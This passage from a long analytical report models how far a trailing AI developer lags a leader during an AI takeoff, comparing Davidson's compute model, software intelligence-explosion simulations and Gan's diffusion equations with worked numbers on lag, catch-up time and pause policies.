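| 5-fold a year | 5.7 years | 12 months | 5 times |
| 10-fold a year | 4 years | 8.4 months | 5 times |
| 100-fold a year | 2 years | 4.2 months | 5 times |

Going from tenfold to hundredfold growth halves both the length of the takeoff and B's lag, but the gap in effective compute stays the same. For two identical developers who share nothing, by contrast, the lag stayed fixed and the gap widened.

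The gap can also be measured by the share of tasks each competitor's AI can do. If that share rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, B can do about 86 percent of tasks when A can do all of them. This holds at every growth rate in the table, because a factor of five is always about 17 percent of the way across four orders of magnitude.

**Short takeoffs with an unchanged lag.** A takeoff can also be short because the gap between 20 and 100 percent of tasks is small. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, tenfold annual growth crosses it in two years, which is also how long hundredfold annual growth takes to cross four orders. B's lag is still 8.4 months, and B can do only about 72 percent of tasks when A finishes. Two takeoffs of equal length can therefore have lags that differ by a factor of two.

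The formula builds in a correlation between the lag and the growth rate of effective compute, but not between the lag and the length of the takeoff. In Davidson's analysis, the size of the gap was the second most important influence on takeoff speed, after the amount of compute needed to automate everything. If fast takeoffs result mainly from small gaps, they won't necessarily come with short lags.

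**The lag shrinks as progress accelerates.** Growth speeds up in Davidson's simulations. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.7 years for computing power per dollar and 2.4 years for software. One year before, the medians are 0.3 and 0.2 years. At those rates, and with no growth in spending, a fivefold ratio would put B about three years behind at the earlier date and about three months behind at the later one. These estimates are rough, because the medians come from separate simulations and the formula underestimates the lag while growth is speeding up. Still, most of the lead, measured in time, disappears without B gaining any ground in compute.

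In this simple case, B's catch-up time equals the calendar lag, as long as software keeps improving at the same pace. If A did much of the world's software research and stopped that too, B would take longer.

### If software spreads with a delay

Davidson connects takeoff speed with the number of competitors, but his equations do not. In the full text of *Takeoff speeds report*, he writes that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world. Other things being equal, he expects that fewer developers will matter and that one of them is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

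That argument needs diffusion to take time. Suppose B gets each of A's improvements in software after a delay D, but still has a constant share of compute. Write gS for the growth rate of software and gC for that of physical compute used in training. B's lag becomes

L = (ln(k) + gS × D)/(gS + gC)

With a six-month delay and Davidson's 2023 growth rates of 2.5-fold a year for software and fourfold for compute, B is 10.8 months behind and A has about eight times as much effective compute. If software improves ten times as fast, B's lag falls to seven months, but A's effective compute rises to 500 times B's. That faster rate matches a scenario from Davidson's talk at Anthropic, in which AI researchers bring four orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

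Davidson's argument therefore holds for the capability gap, which grows enormously, but not for the lead in months, at least with these numbers. Without the delay, the faster software progress would have reduced the lag to less than two months. The delay therefore matters a great deal, but it would make the lag grow only if it were longer than about 14 months, the time physical compute alone takes to grow fivefold. As software progress gets faster, B's lag approaches the length of the delay, falling toward it if the delay is shorter than 14 months and rising toward it if the delay is longer.

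If nothing spreads at all, the formula no longer applies, and a difference in compute can become a difference in software as well.

Sharing software may not even keep the ratio constant. The reviewer doubted that better algorithms multiply the value of every chip by the same amount. In one comparison, the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew with the computing power used. Effective compute, measured in terms of the older design, rose with the 1.18th power of physical compute. A fivefold advantage in chips would then become a 6.7-fold advantage in effective compute, and about 14-fold after three such advances, even if A and B adopted each one on the same day. The evidence comes from a single change of design, so these figures are mainly a reason not to treat the fivefold gap as exact.

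### If the leader takes a larger share of the chips

A constant ratio of compute is least plausible in the fastest takeoffs. Davidson expected a takeoff of less than a year to depend heavily on developers using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run. In 2023 he thought that share could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that the room for growth would shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030.

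If B did the same with its own chips, the ratio would not change. But suppose only A does. Effective compute has been growing tenfold a year for both, and A is five times ahead. Over the next year, A also increases its training run's share of the world total tenfold, so its effective compute grows 100-fold while B's still grows tenfold. At the end of the year, A has 50 times as much as B, and B's lag has risen from 8.4 to 10.2 months. If B's effective compute had also grown 100-fold, the lag would have fallen to 4.2 months.

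So the same hundredfold growth can shorten or lengthen the lag, depending on whether B takes part. Davidson's single frontier would look the same in both cases because it records only the size of the largest run. The leader can't repeat this growth forever, since no training run can use more than all the world's chips, but a takeoff of a year or two may end before the leader reaches that limit.

### What rivals could see or steal

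Davidson gave no figure for one developer's lead over another. His reviewer discussed the effective-compute gap, delays in deployment and the lack of tests against past data, but not competitors. Kannegieter, who reviewed the report separately, gave five arguments for expecting full automation later than Davidson did.

Davidson came closer to the subject in the talk at Anthropic. He thought that several companies might be able to make ten years of software progress in one year, and worried that none of them would know how far the others had got. At the time, Anthropic could estimate how much compute OpenAI would have and when, and so how OpenAI's capabilities would change. Software progress is much harder to observe. In terms of the formula, a company that knows k can work out a rival's lag only if the two share their software. Once they stop sharing, a company might race ahead because it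 suspects that a rival is doing the same.

He also considered theft of a trained AI. This would immediately put B level with A, but B would still have only a fifth of the compute. At tenfold growth with shared software, it would be 8.4 months before B could train an AI as good as the one it stole, and by then A would be 8.4 months ahead again. The theft would have a lasting effect if B used the stolen AI to speed up its own research, which is what Davidson feared.

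## Software intelligence explosion models with two developers

AI researchers could speed up progress soonest in software, because a developer can use a better algorithm almost at once, without waiting for new chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) focuses on software for this reason, though it says the evidence that software alone could drive an explosion is preliminary.

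In models of a software intelligence explosion with two developers, the parameter r determines both whether progress accelerates and whether the leader's software advantage grows. How much the advantage grows depends on several other parameters, most of whose values are guesses.

### Why progress speeds up or fizzles

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy model. An AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it takes 18, the two AIs need three months for the next doubling, and the resulting four AIs need four and a half months for the one after. Progress continues but slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

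If each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the second doubling takes one and a half months and the third takes just over one. Without some limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

The number of AIs doubles with each software doubling, so the dividing line between the fizzle and the explosion is where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last. On that line, r, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, is 1. In the fizzle r is about 0.6, and in the explosion it is about 1.7.

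Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this pace might be similar to the present pace of AI progress from software and hardware together. If r is 3 and the first doubling still takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

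The best data on r come from Epoch AI's study of image recognition, which gives 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These studies measure efficiency and miss most new capabilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and that growth would be absent in an explosion driven by software alone. Their final range is 0.5 to 2, which includes both fizzles and explosions.

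### The growth law

Davidson and Houlden built a simulation on the same idea in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when AI takes over all AI research at one developer, with 30 AI copies replacing each human researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. Software then grows according to

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β) × C^(λ(1 − α))

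S is the level of software, measured by its value to research. S doubles when software improvements help research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. C is the fixed amount of computing power available for experiments.

The exponent on S combines two opposing effects. Doubling S doubles the research labor, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(λα). α is the share of progress that comes from labor rather than experiments (0.5), and λ is a discount for many researchers working in parallel (0.6), so doubling the labor makes progress 23 percent faster. But improvements get harder to find, which multiplies the speed by 2^(−β), a 16 percent reduction when β is 0.25. Overall, progress is about 3.5 percent faster after each doubling.

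In these terms r = λα/β, which is 1.2 with these values. How quickly progress accelerates depends on both r and λα, because each doubling takes 2^(λα(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last.

Davidson and Houlden gave each of the main parameters a range and ran many simulations.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r when AI takes over the research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
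| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λα, the effect of more labor on speed | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

**The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves once AI does all the research. Five AI researchers, when asked directly, gave answers that imply a tenfold speed-up, and the growth law implies 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI will probably have already found the easiest improvements.

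**The value of r** starts from 1.4, the figure for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden raised it to 4 to include new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably decline as software matures. These adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

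**The ceiling** is the best software that a given amount of hardware could ever run. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by adulthood, and they assumed that training the first AI to automate AI research would take 10^28 operations. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency about 10,000-fold. They guessed that better data and learning methods could add another four to ten orders of magnitude.

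The simulations give a 57 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and an 18 percent chance that at least ten years of progress would. The chances of the same progress happening within four months are 41 and 12 percent. In a variant where AI takes over the research gradually, the one-year chances are 59 and 32 percent, partly because Davidson and Houlden used higher values for r and for the distance to the ceiling.

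"Progress" here includes gains from growing computing power, which they assume accounted for half of recent progress. Three years of overall progress from software alone therefore requires six years of software progress. If software progress initially sped up eightfold and held that pace, it would bring four years of overall progress in one year, so a fast takeoff doesn't require r to be far above 1.

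### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model (AI Futures, December 2025) starts before AI can do all the research. It extrapolates METR's measurements of task length to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

Fast coding is of limited use if researchers choose poor experiments. The next stage therefore concerns research taste, or skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher. AI then improves itself without human researchers, and the model tracks its progress toward superintelligence. AI counts as superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

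Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so progress can accelerate even if the number of experiments doesn't grow. Whether it does depends on how quickly taste improves compared with how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With the modelers' central values and taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get shorter. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the model also has the developer's computing power grow, so takeoff can be fast even when progress from taste alone would fizzle out.

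Using parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, the model gives a 26 percent chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43 percent chance within three. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30 and 60 percent, because the model omits AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. A correction in January 2026 slightly slowed the modeled takeoff.

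The model also produces faster takeoffs when the Automated Coder arrives earlier. This is partly because the modelers chose to link the parameters for coding and research taste, so that in simulations where one improves quickly, the other tends to as well. That part of the correlation is an assumption, and Kokotajlo, another of the modelers, was not sure it was correct.

### A follower with half the software

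Let A and B have the same fixed amount of computing power and share nothing. Both have fully automated their research, but A's software is twice as good as B's. Dividing A's growth rate by B's removes everything they have in common:

A's growth rate / B's growth rate = (A's software / B's software)^(β(r − 1))

The exponent is the same as in the growth law, because λα − β equals β(r − 1). If r is above 1, A grows faster and the ratio of A's software to B's rises. If r is 1, the ratio stays at two. If r is below 1, B grows faster and the ratio falls.

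With β set to 1, A grows 1.41 times as fast as B at r = 1.5 and 0.81 times as fast at r = 0.7. These figures exaggerate the effect. At r = 1.5, they require λα to be 1.5, so doubling the number of researchers would almost triple the speed of research. With Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.3 for λα, A grows 1.07 times as fast as B at r = 1.5 and 0.91 times as fast at r = 0.7.

At their median r of 1.2, A grows about 3.5 percent faster than B. The AI Futures Model's central values, applied to research taste alone, imply that B grows about 5 percent faster than A. The models therefore differ on whether the leader's advantage widens, but in both it changes slowly at first.

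The correlation between acceleration and a widening ratio of software efficiency is structural, since it holds for every value of β and λα. B's lag in calendar time, however, stays constant whatever r is, as it does for any two identical developers with fixed compute. At the median initial speed-up, software efficiency that used to double every three months doubles in about 11 days, and B stays 11 days behind.

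### When the ceiling comes into view

Because r falls as software approaches the ceiling, the advantage eventually shrinks even if it grew at first. The figures below apply Davidson and Houlden's rule to both developers. Developer B starts 44 doublings below the ceiling, which is 11 years of progress at four doublings a year.

| r at the start | Highest ratio of A's software to B's | Ratio after A's software has doubled 20 times | B's calendar lag |
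|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2, at the start | 1.02 | 11 days |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 11 days |
| 2.4 | About 200 | About 50, still rising | 11 days |

At r = 1.2, the ratio of A's software efficiency to B's hardly rises before it starts to fall. At r = 2.4, A's software is about 200 times as good as B's after a little over three months, but only 1.6 times as good less than two months later. B catches up in efficiency because A has almost nothing left to discover. A's advantage could still be decisive if A can use it before B catches up.

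Davidson and Houlden warn that the ceiling rule could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might fall steeply long before software reaches the ceiling, or stay high until it is almost there. In the second case, the ratio would keep growing for longer and then collapse more abruptly.

### Fast takeoffs that do not widen the ratio

A takeoff can also be fast because the initial speed-up is large. Doubling it makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. If both developers have already automated their research, A's advantage over B still peaks at the same ratio, but it does so in half the time, and B's lag is also halved. A widening ratio is therefore structurally correlated with acceleration rather than with speed itself, since a takeoff can be fast without accelerating.

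The result changes if only A has automated its research. Suppose that B needs to double its software once more before it can do the same, and that it works at the old pace of one doubling every three months. With an eightfold speed-up and r at 1, A's software doubles eight times before B automates its research, which makes it 256 times as good as it was at the start. With a twofold speed-up, it would be only four times as good.

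This happens even when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, with λα at 0.3 and no ceiling, A's software would still be about 75 times as good as B's when B automated its research, and the ratio would start to shrink only then. So a small difference in software just before automation can matter more than the value of r afterwards.

The example exaggerates the jump, since B's AI would be able to do much of the research before it could do all of it. Gradual automation would speed up both developers and reduce the advantage of being first. The size of these effects depends on how abruptly the last human tasks stop holding research back, which the growth law does not describe.

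**More chips.** The result for r also assumes that the developers have equal computing power. A developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's equation with median values, research speed rises with the 0.6th power of computing power. At r = 1.2, B would need just 6 percent more computing power than A for its software to improve as fast, despite A's twofold advantage in software. With more than that, B would start to catch up.

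If A has five times as much computing power, it progresses 2.6 times as fast even with identical software. The ratio then widens whether r is 1.2 or 0.7. At r = 0.7, it would approach about 1,800 in the very long run if there were no ceiling. With r below 1, the two developers therefore converge only if their computing power is equal or nearly so. A moderate difference in computing power affects the race much more than whether r is 1.2 or 0.7.

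### If experiments hold back the research

The growth law assumes that extra labor can always partly compensate for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that it can't. If labor and experiments are complements (each is of little use without the other), a growing number of AI researchers would eventually be waiting for the same chips, and the explosion would stall.

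A's better software would then give it more researchers but hardly any more progress, and A would already have used up more of the easy improvements than B. With β at 0.25 and no benefit from extra labor, A's software would grow only 0.84 times as fast as B's. So when experiments are extremely scarce and the two developers have equal computing power, their software converges.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get around some of this shortage. More efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also stop unpromising experiments sooner and fix errors before an experiment starts. These methods would raise r, but Eth and Davidson regard the question as open.

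Long training runs could also slow progress, but a developer could use part of its software improvements to shorten them instead of making the AI more capable. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one year hardly changed. In the two-developer case, the same adjustment would mean that the ratio still widens when r is above 1, but more slowly.

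### How much the inputs can support

About 60 percent of the values that Davidson and Houlden allow for r lead to acceleration, so their estimate implies a roughly 40 percent chance that the follower would gain on an equally equipped leader from the start. That estimate depends as much on the range they chose around 1.2 as on the data. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in its specific numbers, especially the distance to the ceiling.

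A critic of their paper thought these warnings were not enough, because the probability distributions, growth equations and thousands of simulations could make readers believe the paper contained more evidence than it did. For example, Davidson and Houlden guessed that better data could make learning between 3 and 300 times more efficient, and the critic asked why not 3,000 or three million times. Several other inputs also rest on guesses, including five researchers' opinions about the initial speed-up.

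One of the paper's authors replied that the model is four lines of code and that most of the paper examines the inputs from several angles. Writing the assumptions down also lets critics change them. The author agreed that the uncertainty about the ceiling was far wider than the simulations allowed, which would make very large explosions more likely. The author also removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast.

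The equations help work out what follows from an assumption, such as how r relates to a widening ratio, but they cannot make a guessed value of r more reliable. The AI Futures Model has the same weakness, since AI Futures based some of its parameters on data and the rest on intuition. Kokotajlo trusted it less for takeoff speed than for the date of automation. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, for the time being, than evidence about particular parameters.

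### Work that includes a trailing developer

Eth and Davidson mention competitors only in their policy suggestions. They think developers would cooperate more readily if each could be sure that no other was building superhuman AI too quickly, since a developer doing so might be "pulling far ahead of the others on short notice." They do not calculate how large that lead could be. They also suggest that companies report their software progress to trusted outsiders. Those reports would provide some of the data needed to add a second developer to a model like theirs.

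Gan models a trailing developer as well as a leader. He assumes a tenfold rise in research productivity, which makes the leader's research faster than the follower's when both have equal computing power, much as an r above 1 does. But the follower also learns from the leader, so its speed doesn't depend only on its own software and chips.

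## How diffusion ties the follower to the leader

A follower that learns from the leader can keep pace with much less research of its own, but it loses that help as it catches up. Gan models both effects with a pair of equations, which can be used to work out how the lead changes when the takeoff speeds up.

### Gan's two equations

F_A and F_B are the positions of the leader A and the follower B on Gan's scale, which runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. Time t is the number of months since A reached 0.

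A's equation is the one already used for developers who share nothing: research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute. At full speed, A spends half its compute on research. With Gan's baseline values, the two speeds per month are

A's speed = 0.0123 × 2^(t/12) × 10^(F_A)

B's speed = 0.0016 × 2^(t/12) × 10^(F_B) + 0.106 × (F_A − F_B)

Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year, which gives the factor 2^(t/12). The power of ten represents the tenfold rise in research productivity over the takeoff. The last term in B's equation is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the gap each month (10.6 percent in the baseline) in addition to B's own research progress. If B overtakes A, the diffusion term is zero.

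B starts 0.058 behind A. Its own research moves it forward 0.0014 a month and diffusion adds 0.0062, so diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress. Its total speed, 0.0076 a month, equals A's speed six months earlier.

In this baseline, B's own research is only 13 percent as fast as A's at the same date and capability. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, A could match B's speed with 1.7 percent of A's research compute.

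### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Suppose A halts when the gap is G₀, and B's own research continues at a constant speed a. Each month the gap shrinks by a + δG. Own research closes a fixed amount, but diffusion closes a fixed share of what is left, so it fades as B approaches. The gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

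T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The quantity u compares diffusion with B's own research at the moment A halts. If B was moving as fast as A until then, its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves a ratio that depends only on u:

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

A follower that learns nothing from the leader has u = 0 and a ratio of 1, so it needs six months to make up a six-month lag. The ratio rises with u because a follower that depends heavily on diffusion covers the last part of the distance slowly, with little help from diffusion. A ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, so about 80 percent of B's progress comes from diffusion. Gan's full model gives 81 percent because B's research also speeds up during the catch-up.

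### Where the six and twelve months come from

Gan's two targets for B, the lag and the catch-up time, are judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), in which Eli Lifland and four colleagues proposed ways to slow American AI development. They estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months in raw capability, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They thought much of China's progress came from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs.

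The 18-month takeoff has even less support. Lifland and his colleagues chose it as an example and said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

Gan used the middle of the range for the lag. With a 12-month catch-up time, the constant-speed formula gives a diffusion share of 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. The range in the original judgment therefore allows for a follower that contributes almost nothing of its own and for one that does nearly half the work itself. The catch-up time matters just as much, since the share would also be 58 percent if China needed nine months to make up a six-month lag.

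### When the follower relies less on the leader

Gan tested what happens if B does more of its own research, keeping the six-month lag throughout. In the first four rows below, he also kept B's initial speed the same, so B makes up for weaker diffusion with stronger research.

| Share of B's initial progress from diffusion | B's own research relative to A's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
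| 61 percent | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41 percent | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with compute equal to A's | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

Catch-up time falls because B's own research does not fade as the gap closes, and it grows with compute.

The baseline may therefore overstate the leader's advantage. If B had a fifth of A's compute and used it equally well, its own research would be 0.45 times as fast as A's. This is the illustrative compute ratio used earlier for Davidson's model. The resulting research speed is close to the third row, where catch-up takes less than eight months. The baseline would be justified only if B had far less compute than that or used it much less productively.

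Reducing diffusion has the opposite effect if B's own research stays the same. When Gan halved δ and changed nothing else, catch-up time rose from 12 months to 14.9, because B started the same distance behind but had less help. In the table, B compensates for the lost diffusion and keeps pace. Whether less diffusion lengthens or shortens a lead in catch-up time therefore depends on what happens to the follower's own research.

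Gan compared this with restrictions on hardware. Cutting the speed of B's own research by a quarter raises catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. In his constant-speed formula, small changes to diffusion and to B's own research matter equally when catch-up time is twice the lag. A 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Diffusion matters more when catch-up time is longer than twice the lag, and own research matters more when it is shorter. He did not model how much such restrictions would cost or whether they could work.

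Catch-up time can also fall while the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both developers pause, but their compute keeps growing. If B secretly resumes after 12 months, it reaches A's frozen level in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it resumes after 24 months, it needs 5.7 months. Gan uses these times in a game about how much monitoring a pause agreement needs.

### What a faster leader does to the lag

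To see how takeoff speed affects the lead, let A advance at a constant speed ν instead of halting. Each month, the gap grows by ν and shrinks by a + δG. These balance at the resting gap:

G* = (ν − a)/δ

The gap moves toward its resting value, G*, from either side, covering half the distance in about 6.5 months at Gan's value of δ. If A progresses more slowly than B does through its own research alone, G* is negative and B eventually overtakes A, unless A finishes first.

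At the resting gap, B moves as fast as A, so the calendar lag is the gap divided by ν:

lag = (1 − a/ν)/δ

If B did no research of its own, it would trail A by 1/δ, or 9.4 months, which is the average time an advance takes to spread from A to B. B's own research shortens this lag in proportion to its speed relative to A's.

If B's own research supplies a fifth of A's speed, as the ratio of catch-up time to lag implies, the lag is 7.5 months. This exceeds the six-month target because Gan fitted his δ to a leader and follower who accelerate, while the equations here assume constant speeds. Fitting the constant-speed equations to the same two targets would give a δ of 13.3 percent and a lag of exactly six months. The comparisons below apply the formulas with Gan's δ, and they matter more than the starting value.

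| What doubles | Calendar lag | Catch-up time | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 months | 15.1 months | 1 (baseline) |
| A's speed | 8.5 months | 21.7 months | 2.25 times |
| A's speed and B's own research | 7.5 months | 15.1 months | 2 times |
| A's speed and δ | 4.2 months | 10.8 months | 1.1 times |
| A's speed, B's own research and δ | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | Unchanged |

When the leader, A, speeds up, the follower's lag grows only if B's own research and diffusion speed up less. Even then, doubling A's speed adds less than a month to the lag, which cannot exceed 9.4 months however fast A moves. The capability gap and the catch-up time have no upper limit. At the resting gap, the catch-up time is ln(ν/a)/δ.

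Which row applies depends on why A is faster. If A alone has better methods or more chips, only its own speed rises. If AI is better at research than expected, B's AI probably is too, and the lag stays the same.

Whether δ would rise is harder to judge. AI that speeds up research could also raise it by helping B understand a paper, reproduce a method or train on A's outputs. But Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from secure against a nation state, so China might obtain superhuman AI right after they build it. It suggests that slowing development while improving security could even lengthen the American lead. In Gan's terms, that policy reduces ν, which narrows the gap, but also reduces δ, which widens it.

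Gan also ran his model with a 36-month takeoff, refitting it so that B again starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Because he chose the initial lead, the fact that it stayed the same is no evidence that takeoff speed and initial lead are unrelated.

In the constant-speed equations, the ratio of catch-up time to lag determines a/ν, and the catch-up time then determines δ, so neither result depends on A's speed. When the model is refitted to the same two targets, B's own research therefore slows in proportion to A's, and δ stays the same (the third row of the table shows this change in reverse). In Gan's accelerating model, refitting changes δ only from 10.6 to 11.2 percent and the initial diffusion share from 81 to 82 percent.

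To test the link between speed and lead, a modeler would have to slow A down and either keep B's parameters fixed or justify a different change to them. Gan's refitting is reasonable for his purpose, which was to find out whether his results about pause agreements hold under a slower takeoff.

### When the leader keeps accelerating

The resting gap is only a rough guide to Gan's takeoff, because A's research capacity and productivity both keep growing. By the end of the 18 months, A is 28 times as fast as it was at the start. The resting gap moves away from the real gap much faster than the real gap can adjust.

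Solving the two equations numerically shows what happens to B.

| | When A starts the takeoff | When A finishes |
|---|---|---|
| B's position | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Capability gap | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| B's calendar lag | 6 months | 4.9 months |

The gap is about eleven times as large at the end, but the lag is a month shorter. B receives part of each advance at once and the rest later. When the latest advances are much larger than earlier ones, even the part B already has equals many months of earlier progress. Catch-up time also falls: Gan reports a minimum of 9.9 months during a full-speed race, compared with 12 at the start.

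With the 36-month takeoff, the same calculation gives a final lag of 4.8 months and a final gap of 0.54. So the final lag is also almost the same in both cases, but again only after the refitting.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does not model the rival. It uses the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate as a fixed deadline, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. But when the rival, B, has its own equation, catch-up time falls, and a 12-month halt near the end of the takeoff would be too long.

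The AI Futures Project would prefer A to slow down late in the takeoff, because progress is riskier then and more capable AI can make better use of the extra time for safety research. The project criticizes limits on the share of compute used for research because most of the time they add comes at low levels of capability.

In Gan's model, B almost catches up if A slows down late. Gan tested a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, which slows A most when its AI is most capable. B's catch-up time falls to 1.5 months at its lowest. Under another of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a rule that makes A do its research with older AI, it falls to 3.9 months. A keeps its lead in both cases, but B has highly capable AI while A is still holding back. Under Gan's assumptions about risk, the ceiling lowers the danger from A's AI but raises the combined danger from A's and B's AI.

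A can recover more easily from an early pause than from a late one. If A pauses for 12 months at the start, B catches up. But A's research capacity has doubled by the time it resumes, so it completes the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. Under Gan's equations, B is then about 0.7 behind when A finishes, slightly further than if A had never paused. After a late pause, A has no period of fast progress left in which to regain its lead.

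In a more extreme case from Gan, B advances from the start while A waits for 36 months, so B overtakes A after a year. A still finishes first, at month 39.6. Its research capacity has grown eightfold, so its takeoff lasts only 3.6 months, while B has had nobody to learn from since taking the lead.

These recoveries depend on B's research being weak. In the baseline, A can stay ahead indefinitely while using 0.86 percent of its compute for research, instead of 50 percent. If B's own research were 0.42 times as fast as A's, as in the row with a 41 percent diffusion share, A would need to use about 9 percent of its compute for research.

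### If a distant leader is harder to learn from

Gan's diffusion term grows in proportion to the gap, however large the gap becomes. This form goes back to Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, who proposed in 1966 that productivity grows faster the further it is behind the technology frontier, and that education speeds up the process. Economists have since applied it to countries that learn from a technological leader. With this form, if the leader pulls away, diffusion always increases until the follower is growing just as fast.

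Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare it with a logistic form, which also multiplies the diffusion term by the ratio of the follower's technology level to the leader's. This makes learning harder when the leader is very far ahead. Diffusion is fastest at an intermediate distance, and a follower that is weak enough falls further behind forever.

Let the leader's technology grow at a rate h and the follower's own research contribute growth g. The parameter c plays the part of δ. In the long run, the follower's lag is

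with the Nelson–Phelps form: ln[1 + (h − g)/c]/h

with the logistic form: −ln[1 − (h − g)/c]/h

For small gaps, both reduce to the lag formula above, but they differ greatly when the leader is fast. The example below sets g to 1 percent a month and c to Gan's 10.6 percent.

| Form of diffusion | Lag if the leader grows 5 percent a month | Lag if it grows 10 percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson–Phelps | 6.4 months | 6.1 months |
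| Logistic | 9.4 months | 19 months |

With the logistic form, a faster leader gains a much longer lead in time. If it grows faster than g + c, about 11.6 percent a month, the lag increases without limit. With the Nelson–Phelps form, the same acceleration shortens the lag slightly. Whether speed lengthens the lead therefore depends on which form the model uses, even though the two forms give almost the same results while the competitors are close together.

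Benhabib and Spiegel tested the forms on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the data favored the logistic one. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They did not consider this count a formal test because they had derived the threshold from the same data. AI developers also differ greatly from countries, and chips or engineers may limit them instead of schooling. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Gan's form holds when A is far ahead, as it is at the end of his takeoff.

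*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. Across 12 developers with enough releases, new models improved more in the categories, such as coding or creative writing, where their developer had been further behind the best rival. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

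This would happen if developers learn from whoever is ahead, but it could also happen without diffusion, because a developer that has neglected mathematics may have many easy improvements left to make by itself. Raman and colleagues separated the gap into the developer's own weakness and the strength of its best rival, and found that the extra improvement was associated mainly with the developer's own weakness. In Gan's equation the two should matter equally, because only the difference between A and B enters the diffusion term. The estimate also compares categories from one release to the next, so it gives no monthly rate to compare with Gan's 10.6 percent.

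## How AI 2027 sets the gap between the United States and China

Gan's equations calculate where the follower is at every date. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, calculates how fast the leader advances but assumes how far behind China is. The leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the follower is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese one.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

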